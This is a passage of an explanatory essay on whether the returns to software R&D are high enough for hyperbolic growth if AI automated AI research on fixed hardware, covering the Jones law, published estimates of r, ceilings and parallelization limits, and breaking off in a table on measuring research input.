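# Are the returns to software R&amp;D high enough for hyperbolic growth in software alone?

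## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

The returns to software research and development (R&D) measure how much better software becomes when more research goes into it. Economists have studied the same quantity for crop yields, medicines and computer chips, mostly to learn why economies grow. Suppose that artificial intelligence (AI) systems did all the research that improves AI software, and that the stock of computers stayed the same. Better software would let those computers do more research, which would improve the software again. Studies of AI use the returns to estimate whether each round of improvement would lead to a larger or smaller next round.

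In the simplest model, whether software progress speeds up or slows down without new hardware depends on one number, the returns to research effort, or r. This is how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input, meaning all the research done to date. If r is above 1, progress would speed up, which Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and much of the writing since call a "software intelligence explosion". If r is below 1, progress would continue but slow down.

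The answer matters because software can improve on a much shorter cycle than hardware. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that chips and data centres take years to build, whereas a developer can put a better AI system to work on further research almost immediately. If r is above 1, AI progress could therefore outpace the growth of computing hardware, and years of advances could happen in months. Full automation is still hypothetical, but less remote than it was. Chan and colleagues cite figures from the AI company Anthropic, where the share of R&D work that AI did on its own, with only broad human oversight, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August.

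### Doing the same task with less computing

In this debate, software progress means doing the same task with less computing. For example, a program that looks for a name in an alphabetical list of a million people by starting at the top and reading down needs half a million comparisons on average. A program that opens the list in the middle, discards the half that cannot contain the name, and repeats the step on what remains needs about twenty. The second program does the same job on the same computer with roughly one 25,000th of the work.

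Software efficiency, written A, is the factor by which the computing needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen since a starting date. If a calculation took 100 hours in one year and takes 25 hours on the same machine four years later, A has risen from 1 to 4, which is two doublings. The gain depends on the size of the job. On a list of ten names, for example, the clever program saves only a couple of comparisons. Any single figure for A is therefore an average over jobs that somebody chose.

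Computer vision, the recognition of what a picture shows, is a well-studied case in AI. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses an estimate that the efficiency of computer vision doubled every nine months between 2012 and 2022. That is a little over thirteen doublings in ten years, so by 2022 developers could train a program to a given accuracy with about one ten-thousandth of the computing needed in 2012. Other software has improved much more slowly. For linear programming, the mathematics behind many timetables and delivery plans, the same study gives a ninefold gain over twenty years, or one doubling every 6.3 years.

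Greater efficiency completes the feedback loop in the opening question. If a company's computers can run 1,000 AI researchers, and better software then halves the computing each one needs, the same computers can run 2,000. This requires savings in the computing used to *run* a system, but the computer vision figure is for the computing used to *train* one, and the two don't necessarily change together.

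### Exponential, slower and hyperbolic growth

The possible paths of A are easiest to compare by their successive doubling times. In each of the three paths below, the first doubling takes two years.

| Growth | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower than exponential | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years | 16 years | 32 years | 2,046 years |
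| Exponential | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 20 years |
| Hyperbolic | 2 years | 1 year | 6 months | 3 months | 6 weeks | just under 4 years |

If t is the number of years elapsed and A starts at 1, the slow path is the straight line 1 + t/2, the exponential is 2 to the power t/2, and the hyperbolic path is 4/(4 − t). All three reach A = 2 at year two and then diverge. The hyperbolic path has no finite value at year four, because its denominator reaches zero. Its successive doublings take 2, 1, ½, ¼ years and so on, which add up to 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

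Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the example in the hyperbolic row to a 1985 paper by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined AI taking over the work behind Moore's law, the regular doubling of what computer chips can do. Each doubling of computing speed also doubles the speed of the digital researchers, so the next doubling takes half as long. Solomonoff's example was about hardware, but the arithmetic is the same when software improves on fixed hardware.

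Halving the doubling time at every step is an extreme case. Growth is also hyperbolic if each doubling takes 90% as long as the one before (2 years, then 1.8, then 1.62), because the times still add up to a finite total of 20 years. Ten doublings then take about 13 years, compared with 20 for exponential growth with a constant doubling time of 2 years. But with ordinary measurement noise, the two curves would be hard to distinguish from the first two or three doublings alone.

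Not every accelerating curve is hyperbolic. Ord gives the example of a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued, the growth rate would rise forever, yet the quantity would be finite on every date. Its doubling times would shrink, but too slowly for their sum to be finite. "Hyperbolic" is best kept for growth whose equation reaches infinity at a finite date. Hardly anyone takes that infinity literally, and Ord is not sure that any researcher in the field does. The usual view is that the equation may accurately describe a stretch of real progress, possibly a very large one, before physical or practical limits take over.

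### From Good's argument to the first software estimates

The feedback argument goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined educating a machine, teaching it how it was built, and asking it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". He thought an "explosive development in science" would follow, and guessed that it would happen in 1978. In the better-known 1965 version, quoted in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines", leading to an "intelligence explosion".

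Good's argument establishes that a loop exists, but not how strong it is. Each better machine adds design ability, but the next improvement may also require more of it. If the ability required grows faster than the ability available, the explosion peters out. Later writers stated the missing premise explicitly. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers, whom Cunningham also quotes, called it the "proportionality thesis", the claim that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

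Economists had meanwhile been working on the same premise with human researchers. In the growth models of the early 1990s, by Paul Romer and others, an economy's growth rate was proportional to the number of people doing research, so twice as many researchers meant twice the growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected that research had expanded in industrialised economies without a matching acceleration in growth. Jones changed the model so that the stock of existing ideas affects how hard the next one is to find. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, explains that exponential growth then cannot last with a constant number of researchers. If the number of researchers itself grows exponentially, the growth rate of ideas settles at a fixed multiple, r, of the growth rate of researchers. If r were 0.5 and the number of researchers rose by 4% a year, the stock of ideas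 would in the long run rise by 2% a year.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measured how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of computer chip density every two years. By the time of the study, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The paper found the same pattern across industries, products and firms. Growth held up because rising research effort made up for falling productivity per researcher.

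This does not refute Good. Some forty years of Moore's law come to about twenty doublings of chip density, while an 18-fold rise in researchers is a little over four doublings. Dividing the first by the second gives a rough r of nearly 5, far above 1, even though Moore's law became the standard example of ideas getting harder to find. For the productivity of the American economy as a whole, the estimate from the same research is about 0.32. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but a feedback loop depends on whether they get harder to find more slowly than the research force grows. With human researchers, that growth depends on hiring. In Good's scenario, it comes from the research itself, which produces more researchers.

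In 2024 Erdil and colleagues, then at the research group Epoch AI, brought the two lines of work together and estimated r for software. They covered the chess program Stockfish, computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error), linear programming, and SAT solvers, which work out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. The estimate for chess, where the data were best, was slightly below 1, but its uncertainty range extended above 1. The middle estimates for the other four were above 1 but rested on much thinner data. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary for general readers, concluded that the returns might be high enough for hyperbolic growth in software alone, "although the evidence is not conclusive". This was partly because data were scarce, and partly because software had always improved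 alongside rapidly improving hardware, so nobody had seen how it would progress without hardware improvements.

Newer estimates have not settled the question. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (November 2026), a survey of self-improving AI, still calls for future research on whether such improvements compound from one generation of systems to the next.

### A few statistical terms

Many published estimates of r lie so close to the threshold that their stated uncertainty often matters more than the central figure.

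A standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if researchers repeated the calculation with new data sets of the same size. As a rule of thumb, the range within two standard errors of the estimate will contain the true value about 95% of the time. An estimate of r = 1.3 with a standard error of 0.2 therefore gives a range of 0.9 to 1.7, which suggests that growth would accelerate but doesn't rule out that it would fade.

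That approach needs a reasonable number of observations. For most kinds of software there is only a single average growth rate covering many years, so Erdil and colleagues used Bayesian methods instead. These start from a *prior*, a spread of probabilities over the possible values of r before considering the data. The probability of each value then rises or falls depending on how well that value predicts the data, and the resulting spread is the *posterior*. Their prior was deliberately vague, with 90% of the probability between 0.0267 and 37.5. One growth rate for computer vision, together with a count of the researchers publishing on it, narrowed the range to between 0.821 and 2.420.

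Ranges like these are *credible intervals*. A 90% credible interval contains the true value with 90% probability, provided that the prior is reasonable and the equation behind the calculation is right. The proviso is a serious one. If the equation is wrong, more data can produce a narrow interval around a wrong number, and with a single observation there is no way to check. Erdil and colleagues themselves warn that their intervals understate the real uncertainty. (They print the words "confidence interval" over them, a term that statisticians usually reserve for ranges of the standard-error kind.)

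Growth rates in this literature are often in *log points* per year. The rate is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the final value to the initial value, divided by the number of years. One doubling a year is 0.69 log points a year, the natural logarithm of 2. A doubling every nine months, the pace for computer vision, is 0.92, and a doubling every two years is 0.35. In ordinary percentages, these last two rates are 152% and 41% a year. Successive changes add up to the total change in log points but not in percentages. A rise of 100% followed by a fall of 50% leaves a quantity where it began, and in log points these changes are +0.69 and −0.69, which sum to zero. Log points also make doublings easy to compare. If efficiency grows by 0.6 log points a year while research effort grows by 0.4, efficiency doubles one and a half times for every doubling of effort.

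## The threshold: when growth becomes hyperbolic, how fast, and for how long

Most estimates of r rest on an equation that Jones introduced in 1995 for the productivity of whole economies. Erdil and colleagues, who apply it to software, call it the Jones law of motion:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

The left-hand side is the growth rate of software efficiency, A. On the right, I is research input, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The difficulty exponent, β, measures how fast improvements get harder to find. If β is 1 and the team stays the same size, the growth rate halves each time efficiency doubles. The parallel-effort exponent, λ, measures how much a larger team raises the growth rate. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate if λ is 1, but raises it by only about half if λ is 0.6, because some of them duplicate each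 other's work.

The returns to research effort are the ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β. To see why, suppose that research input I grows exponentially. The growth rate of A can stay constant only if A^(−β) falls as fast as I^λ rises, which requires A to double λ/β times whenever I doubles. Cumulative research input grows at the same rate as I in this case, so λ/β is also the number of efficiency doublings per doubling of cumulative research input.

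### Where the threshold comes from

If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, c, the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to efficiency, and research input is I = cA. Putting cA in place of I gives

dA/dt = g · A^(1+λ−β)

where g, which equals θ · c^λ, is the growth rate at the start, when A is 1.

The simplest case is λ = 1, where research effort just adds up. If r is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes four times as much research as the one before. The workforce has only doubled in the meantime, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. If r is 2, each doubling takes 1.41 times as much research as the one before, and the doubled workforce finishes it in 71% of the time. If r is 1, the required research and the workforce both double, so every doubling takes the same time.

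The general solution has three forms, where t is the time since full automation.

| Returns | Efficiency at time t | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|
| r below 1 | (1 + (β−λ)·g·t)^(1/(β−λ)) | A power of time, slower than any exponential |
| r = 1 | e^(g·t) | Exponential |
| r above 1 | (1 − (λ−β)·g·t)^(−1/(λ−β)) | Hyperbolic, infinite at t = 1/((λ−β)·g) |

The slow, exponential and hyperbolic paths in the earlier table of doubling times are the cases where λ−β equals −1, 0 and 1. A company with more computers starts with a larger g and, if r is above 1, reaches the critical date sooner. But neither c nor θ affects which row of the table applies.

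Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, which matters when comparing papers. Both definitions put the threshold at 1, but they can give different values away from it. Erdil and colleagues fitted exponents of λ = 0.392 and β = 0.476 to the chess program Stockfish, which makes r about 0.82 on the definition used here and 0.92 on Ord's.

### The ratio sets the direction, the difference sets the speed

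Under full automation, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 1.4 and β = 1, that factor is 0.76. If the first doubling took one year, the second would take about nine months and the third about seven. With the chess exponents, the factor is 1.06, so each doubling takes 6% longer than the last.

The speed of the change therefore depends on the difference between λ and β, and the same r can go with very different speeds. In the table below, r is always 1.4 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The last column shows the time until progress is ten times as fast as at the start.

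| λ | β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time to a tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.25 | 93% | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 87% | 2.6 years |
| 1.4 | 1 | 76% | 17 months |
| 2.8 | 2 | 57% | 9 to 10 months |

All four rows are consistent with the evidence from computer vision. Erdil and colleagues' 90% range for r in that field runs from 0.8 to 2.4, a factor of three, but their range for β runs from 0.22 to 4.05 and their range for λ from 0.29 to 6.02. A single average growth rate constrains the ratio of the exponents somewhat, but it barely constrains their size. Predicting the date of an intelligence explosion therefore requires a separate estimate of λ or β in addition to r.

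Close to the threshold, it is hard to observe even whether growth is speeding up or slowing down. Suppose the chess exponents were swapped, so that λ = 0.476, β = 0.392 and r = 1.21 instead of 0.82. If the first doubling took a year in both cases, efficiency after three years would have risen 9.1-fold with the higher r and 7.2-fold with the lower one, compared with 8-fold under exponential growth. Ordinary errors in measuring software efficiency could easily hide such a gap. Yet the equation with the higher r reaches infinity after a little under 18 years, by which time the other gives an improvement of about 5,000-fold.

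### When the workforce does not grow in step with efficiency

The step I = cA holds by definition if A measures savings in running an AI system. The best-known estimates for AI measure savings in training, which may enlarge the workforce by more or less than equal savings in running the system would.

Suppose that the workforce grows as A^φ, so that I = c · A^φ. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(φλ−β), and it rises over time only if φλ is greater than β. Dividing both sides by φβ gives the corrected threshold:

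r > 1/φ

If doubling training efficiency raises the workforce by only 41%, φ is 0.5 and r has to exceed 2 for growth to be hyperbolic. If it quadruples the workforce, φ is 2 and r has to exceed only 0.5.

The same condition follows from a more general one in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which is stated in terms of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Progress accelerates without outside help when a 1% rise in A raises dA/dt by more than 1%, counting every route by which A affects it. In the Jones law, A affects dA/dt directly, with an elasticity of 1−β, and through the workforce, with an elasticity of φλ. Their sum exceeds 1 when φλ exceeds β. This version doesn't require constant exponents. Cunningham and colleagues expect elasticities to change as one input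 or another becomes scarce, in which case software growth could accelerate for a while and then slow down.

Evidence on φ is thin and mixed. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) infers from research on the best size for a language model that a fourfold gain in training efficiency makes a model two to four times cheaper to run, which puts φ between 0.5 and 1. But a developer can also use the saving to train a more capable system at the same cost. Forethought estimates that the capability gain from one doubling of training efficiency is worth 1.7 doublings of the workforce based on small machine-learning experiments, or 2.5 based on studies of human productivity, and it settles on 2.

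The choice of φ can determine whether progress accelerates or fades. Suppose r is 1.4 for training efficiency, which is roughly the middle estimate for computer vision. If φ is 0.5, the effective value, φr, is 0.7 and progress fades. If φ is 2, φr is 2.8 and progress accelerates strongly. Chan and colleagues assume φ is 1 for capability gains and call this assumption "potentially questionable".

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a reason for doubting the high values. In its model, a more capable AI can take on a wider range of research tasks, but the same computers then have to cover all of them, so capability adds no labour. Only efficiency gains enlarge the workforce, as population growth does in models of human economies. Without them, the number of AI researchers is fixed, which cannot sustain even exponential growth. This result depends heavily on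 treating capability as the range of tasks an AI can do. Chan and colleagues suggest that one brilliant researcher may be able to find what a thousand mediocre ones would miss. If so, capability contributes more than it does in this model.

### Growing hardware lowers the bar

All of this assumes a fixed stock of computers. In an appendix to their paper, Erdil and colleagues let the stock grow. Output in their model economy is A · K^α, where K is capital (machines of every kind) and α is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. The economy reinvests part of its output in more capital, and the capital does the research.

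Steady exponential growth requires capital and output to grow at the same rate. A must then grow 1−α times as fast as capital, while the Jones law requires A to grow r times as fast as capital. Both can hold only if r + α = 1, which is the new threshold. Output grows hyperbolically when r + α is above 1 and as a power of time when it is below 1.

The threshold for r falls from 1 to 1−α because better technology raises output, which pays for more capital, which raises output again. On the steady path, each doubling of A therefore comes with 1/(1−α) doublings of capital, which is more than one. If α is 0.4, r only has to exceed 0.6, so the chess estimate of 0.82 would be high enough, but the figure of 0.32 for the American economy would not. Adding capital means building factories and power stations, so the acceleration could take far longer to start.

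If r is less than 1 but the stock of computers grows exponentially for reasons unrelated to software, the growth rate of efficiency settles at r/(1−r) times the growth rate of the hardware instead of fading to zero. With the chess exponents the multiple is 4.7, so if the number of computers doubled every year, efficiency would eventually double 4.7 times a year. An r below 1 therefore rules out runaway growth on fixed hardware, but progress could still be very fast while companies keep adding chips.

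### A tenfold speed-up in 17 months

Chan and colleagues use the fixed-hardware equation to work out how soon progress could become ten times as fast as today. They take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of published central estimates for three subfields of AI research. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Raising the growth rate tenfold takes log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5 doublings. For the first doubling they assume 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long training efficiency takes to double through software improvements alone. They round up to nine doublings and add the times:

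4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The exact solution gives the same answer more directly. On a hyperbolic path, the growth rate reaches ten times its starting value when nine tenths of the time until infinite efficiency has passed. Here the equation predicts infinite efficiency about 19 months after the start, so growth reaches ten times its starting rate at about 17 months. Only two months separate the two, which is a good reason not to extend the equation much further.

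The pace would reach tenfold only at the end of the 17 months. By then, efficiency would have risen a little under 400-fold, an improvement that would have taken just over three years at a steady 4.5 months per doubling. The 17 months would therefore contain about twice the usual amount of progress, most of it near the end.

The calculation assumes that AI does every research task from the first day and that neither data nor computing power for experiments ever runs short. Both assumptions favour acceleration. It also assumes that the AI workforce grows in proportion to A, so φ is 1, which could be too high or too low. But it starts from today's pace, as if replacing human researchers with AI gave no immediate boost, and this favours slower growth. Chan and colleagues' figures suggest that there would be a boost. They divide the amount of text that OpenAI's computers can generate in a day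 by the amount an AI system produces on a research task that would take a person a day. This gives the equivalent of between 2 million and 200 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ.

The exponents are the weakest part. The averages don't show how uncertain r is. Its 90% ranges in the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so a value below 1 remains plausible in two of them. A λ of 1.4 is also odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually expect less than twice as fast. Forethought uses λ = 0.6. If we lower λ to 0.6 but keep Chan and colleagues' ratio of exponents, the 17 months becomes about three years.

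### Ceilings on software progress

The Jones law puts no upper limit on A, but software has one. No program will ever get the performance of a top human expert out of a pocket calculator. Chan and colleagues accept that r must fall below 1 at some point for this reason, but how much software can improve before then is an open question.

Forethought gives the most detailed estimate of how far training efficiency can improve. It estimates that when AI first automates AI research completely, training efficiency will be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) below its effective limit. This range combines the gains needed to match the efficiency of human learning with the gains possible beyond that. Human learning from birth to adulthood takes the equivalent of roughly 10^24 arithmetic operations. If training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28, AI would need to gain 4 orders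 of magnitude to learn as efficiently as people do, and Forethought widens this to between 2 and 6.

The rest is the gap between human learning and the best possible learning. The brain sees far too little data for its size by the standards of language models, and correcting this could bring a gain of a factor of 10 to 100,000. Better-chosen and better-presented material might add a factor of 3 to 300, and freedom from the brain's physical constraints, such as slow signals between distant regions, another 3 to 100. Together with four smaller items, these gains total 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Forethought reduces the upper figure to 10 orders of magnitude because some of the gains may overlap.

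Forethought admits to a fair amount of guesswork here. The largest item rests on the assumption that a rule found for language models also holds for brains. Past experience offers little support for gains on this scale, since the largest documented improvement Forethought cites is a factor of 100 over three years, in training a model as good as GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Forethought also mentions that Erdil and Barnett doubt a software explosion would continue for more than one order of magnitude. With Chan and colleagues' exponents, a tenfold gain in efficiency would make progress only about 2.5 times as fast.

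Software progress can stop accelerating long before efficiency gets near its ceiling, even if that ceiling is distant. In Forethought's model, r falls by the same amount with every doubling of efficiency and reaches zero at the ceiling. From its median starting value of 1.2, r drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling. If the ceiling is 11 orders of magnitude away, this takes about a 70-fold improvement, and progress continues more and more slowly from then on.

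The same rule greatly weakens the 17-month calculation. With Chan and colleagues' exponents and a ceiling 11 orders of magnitude away, the pace peaks at about five times its starting value. With a ceiling 6 orders of magnitude away, it peaks at two to three times, and only the most distant ceiling in the range, at 16, allows roughly a tenfold pace. The straight-line decline in r is a guess. Forethought points out that returns could stay high until the last order of magnitude, or collapse much earlier because further gains need huge experiments.

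Forethought nevertheless puts the chance that software alone would compress more than three years of overall AI progress into one year at about 60%, and the chance of compressing more than ten years at about 20%. These odds depend a good deal on a one-off jump in the pace of software progress when AI takes over the research, which is separate from r. The model assumes the jump is by a factor of between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to software, so a year at eight times the usual software pace amounts to four years of overall progress, even if r is exactly 1 and the pace doesn't increase afterwards.

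### The time each round takes

The differential equation also assumes that every gain feeds back immediately. In practice, developers must design, train and deploy a system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time and shows that it matters more for a true runaway than the size of the gain in each cycle.

Suppose that each generation takes three months and adds the square of current efficiency, A, to the total. If A started at 1 and the feedback were continuous, A would reach infinity after three months. In steps, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after 15 months. This growth is faster than any exponential, yet A is finite on every date, because only a finite number of steps come before it. A can reach infinity only if the generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many fit into a finite period. Halving the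 generation time at each step is fast enough, but times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on shrink too slowly, because their sum grows without limit.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero, so he expects an explosion to go through phases. Growth would speed up while automation shortened the cycle from human to machine timescales, settle into a very fast exponential once the cycle could get no shorter, and finally level off near a ceiling. This weakens the case for hyperbolic growth in the strict sense, but it is much less reassuring about the practical consequences, as the jump from 1 to 3.3 million illustrates.

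At present the slowest step is probably training, which Chan and colleagues put at three months or more for the largest systems. Developers could partly avoid this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by using efficiency gains to shorten training. Forethought tested the second option by assuming that the length of a training run must halve whenever the pace of progress doubles. In a typical case, doubling the pace then takes six doublings of efficiency instead of five. The odds of compressing three or ten years of progress into one hardly changed. But this variant lets training runs shrink indefinitely, and Ord doubts that they can.

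Ord also concludes that if growth need not follow a simple power law, no measurement over a limited range can confirm or rule out a runaway. The outcome depends on how returns and generation times behave at levels of efficiency that nobody has reached. An estimate of r above 1 is still evidence for acceleration, but only over the range it came from.

### Work that cannot be done in parallel

If λ is constant, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast, however small λ is. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, disputes this with the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double its productivity in the next ten minutes. They would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over, and each round would depend on the results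 of the last.

The extrapolation is especially risky for automated research, because the workforce could grow far beyond anything in the historical data. Forethought assumes that full automation would multiply research labour by 900. Under the Jones law with λ = 1.4, that implies a growth rate about 14,000 times higher. Forethought's own median estimate for the initial jump is a factor of 8, partly because it accounts for limits on computing power for experiments. Chan and colleagues similarly warn that economists have tested these equations against growth of a few per cent a year.

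Trammell therefore adds a limit on how many researchers can work usefully at the same time. The limit depends on what Trammell calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods for dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results. Software that lets a team of AI agents share a project is one example. Whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization technology, then determines effective research input.

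The outcome depends on how fast the limit rises. If it rises at least as fast as the AI workforce, the usual threshold applies unchanged. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology itself, growth still explodes, but later. If it rises just fast enough to support exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate once but not keep it rising. In the earlier correction, a slowly rising limit acts like a low φ, because doubling the number of AI researchers less than doubles the number who can contribute.

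Two features of AI research could make the limit matter. Training runs and experiments include calculations that have to be done in sequence, so extra computers let a laboratory run more experiments at once but don't make any of them finish sooner. Researchers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. AI systems should be better at this than people, because a new copy starts with everything its predecessor knew and can read the complete record of every experiment. Trammell expects this advantage to produce a large jump when AI takes over from human researchers, but a single jump doesn't keep the limit rising afterwards.

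Nobody has yet measured how fast the limit rises. In Trammell's model, an r above 1 is no longer enough to predict an explosion on fixed hardware, though an r below 1 still rules one out. Historical estimates below 1 would therefore still be evidence against an explosion.

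## Choosing what to count as progress and as research effort

Estimating r requires choosing one data series to measure software efficiency, A, and another to measure research input, I. Since r is roughly the growth rate of A divided by that of I, an error in either series leads directly to an error in r. Erdil and colleagues consider the problems of measuring both largely intractable with current techniques, and more elaborate statistics do not remove them.

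### Two ways to measure efficiency

Nobody observes software efficiency, A, directly. Researchers can record how much computing a program used and how well it performed, but A also depends on how much computing an older program would have needed to perform equally well, and often nobody has run the older program at that scale. Test scores are a poor substitute because equal gains in percentage points can reflect very different improvements. Going from 89% to 94% accuracy removes just under half of the errors, while going from 94.99% to 99.99% removes all but about one in 500.

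The more direct method is to fix a score and track how much computing it takes to reach that score. Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) uses the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that set off the boom in neural networks. AlexNet's five best guesses included the correct label for 79.1% of the test pictures. Hernandez and Brown trained newer programs, mostly from published code, and measured how much computing each needed to match AlexNet. By 2019 the best program needed 44 times less computing than AlexNet, so efficiency had doubled every 16 months. It made 22 times fewer passes through the training pictures, and each pass took half the computing.

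The figure of 44 is sensitive to small decisions. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. The rate also varied by task. In machine translation, Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold gain in three years, or a doubling every six months. Their method starts counting only when some program first reaches a given score, so it leaves out the research that made that score possible. They think this research was probably the larger part of progress. For example, enlarging an earlier game-playing program until it played Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much computing as AlphaGo used.

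The other method is to fit an equation to many published results. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, predicted a program's accuracy from its training compute, the number of training pictures and the year of publication. If later programs are more accurate with the same compute and number of pictures, the difference counts as better software. One extra year was worth about as much as 2.5 times the compute, which gives the nine-month doubling time for computer vision.

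This method uses programs at every level of accuracy, but it needs more assumptions. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed a constant rate of improvement because they had too few results to estimate each year separately. Their estimate therefore can't be used to tell whether progress was slowing down, which is what someone estimating β would most like to know. It is also imprecise, with a 95% range for the doubling time of 4 to 25 months. Even if the research input were known exactly, r could vary by a factor of six across that range.

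The two methods give halving times of 16 and nine months for the same set of pictures over much the same period. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute the gap partly to AlexNet's low score, since older programs can reach an easy target with a little more computing but may never reach a hard one. By their calculations, the computing needed halves every 6.7 months for 80% accuracy on the first guess and about every three weeks for 88%. But they still get 7.7 months at 60%, which is close to AlexNet's score, so the low target cannot explain most of the gap. They also suggest that re-running old programs with modern software tools makes them look better than they were. Chance alone may explain the gap, since 16 months lies well inside their range.

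The estimate of r depends heavily on the doubling time. Erdil and colleagues make a quick estimate by dividing the rate implied by a nine-month doubling time by the growth rate of the number of authors, which gives an r of 1.45. With a 16-month doubling time and the same growth in authors, r would be about 0.8.

### Gains that depend on scale

The gain can depend on scale, as it does when searching through a list of names. Erdil and Besiroglu mention an experiment in which a miniature vision transformer, a modern type of image-recognition network, performed badly when limited to the amount of computing that a 1989 network used.

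The 4.5-month doubling time in the 17-month calculation comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which assumes that better software adds the same amount of capability at every training budget. Its appendix considers the alternative, in which better software makes capability rise faster as the budget grows. In that case, a developer with a large budget gains more from the same research than one with a small budget.

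*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that language models have followed the second pattern. Developers who kept scaling up their computing with the leaders saw efficiency gains of tens of thousands of times, while smaller developers' gains were much closer to those from better hardware. The measured rate of progress therefore depends on which scale and which older program researchers choose for comparison.

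A software explosion on fixed hardware would have to happen without that growth in scale. If developers had kept the same computers, some past efficiency gains would not have occurred or would have been much smaller. Chan and colleagues warn that existing estimates of r are too high to the extent that this is true. The relevant figure would be the efficiency gain at the scale a developer has already reached.

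### Savings in running, training and learning

The threshold of r = 1 applies when progress is measured as inference efficiency, because gains in inference efficiency translate directly into more AI researchers. Estimates based on training efficiency also need the correction φ. Sample efficiency, which Erdil and colleagues used for reinforcement learning, is a less direct measure still, because a program might learn a game from half as many rounds but do twice as much calculation on each, leaving total training compute unchanged.

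Most estimates use training efficiency because more data on it exist. Hernandez and Brown chose it because they cared more about which systems people could build than about how much computing was needed to run them. They also briefly compared training and running efficiency for image recognition. The computing needed to run a program with AlexNet's accuracy halved every 15 months, against 16 months for training. For the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger network from 2015, the figures were 13 and 17 months. If the savings in computing for running programs were the only effect on the workforce, φ would be between about 1.1 and 1.3. This range rests on only two comparisons, both in one field and from before 2020.

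For language models, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* starts from the right quantity, the inference compute needed for a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Its source estimates this from the prices of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, after removing the effect of better hardware. By this estimate, inference efficiency grew by 1.17 log points a year, doubling about every seven months. Because the estimate covers few models and a short period, the paper pools it with three estimates of training efficiency to get 0.92. Staff at the leading laboratories grew by 0.86 log points a year, so r is 1.07 with the pooled figure and would be 1.36 with the inference figure alone. In the paper's simulations, the rate of efficiency growth accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all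 the other quantities combined.

Measuring progress by inference still gives different results for different tasks. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of a given level of language-model performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level and the test. Better hardware explains part of the fall, but not why some tasks became cheaper so much faster than others. Chan and colleagues also point out that most estimates of r leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better ways of connecting a model to software tools. Including these would raise those estimates.

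### What to count as research

Research input is no easier to measure. The main candidates all have known faults.

| Measure | Used for | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of papers | Computer vision, reinforcement learning | Leaves out unpublished company research; depends on which papers belong to the field |
| Laboratory staff | Language models | Includes people who do no research; leaves out universities and other companies |
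| Spending | The American economy | Needs a correction for changing wages and prices |
| Tests run | Computer chess | Treats good and bad ideas alike; depends on the computers available |

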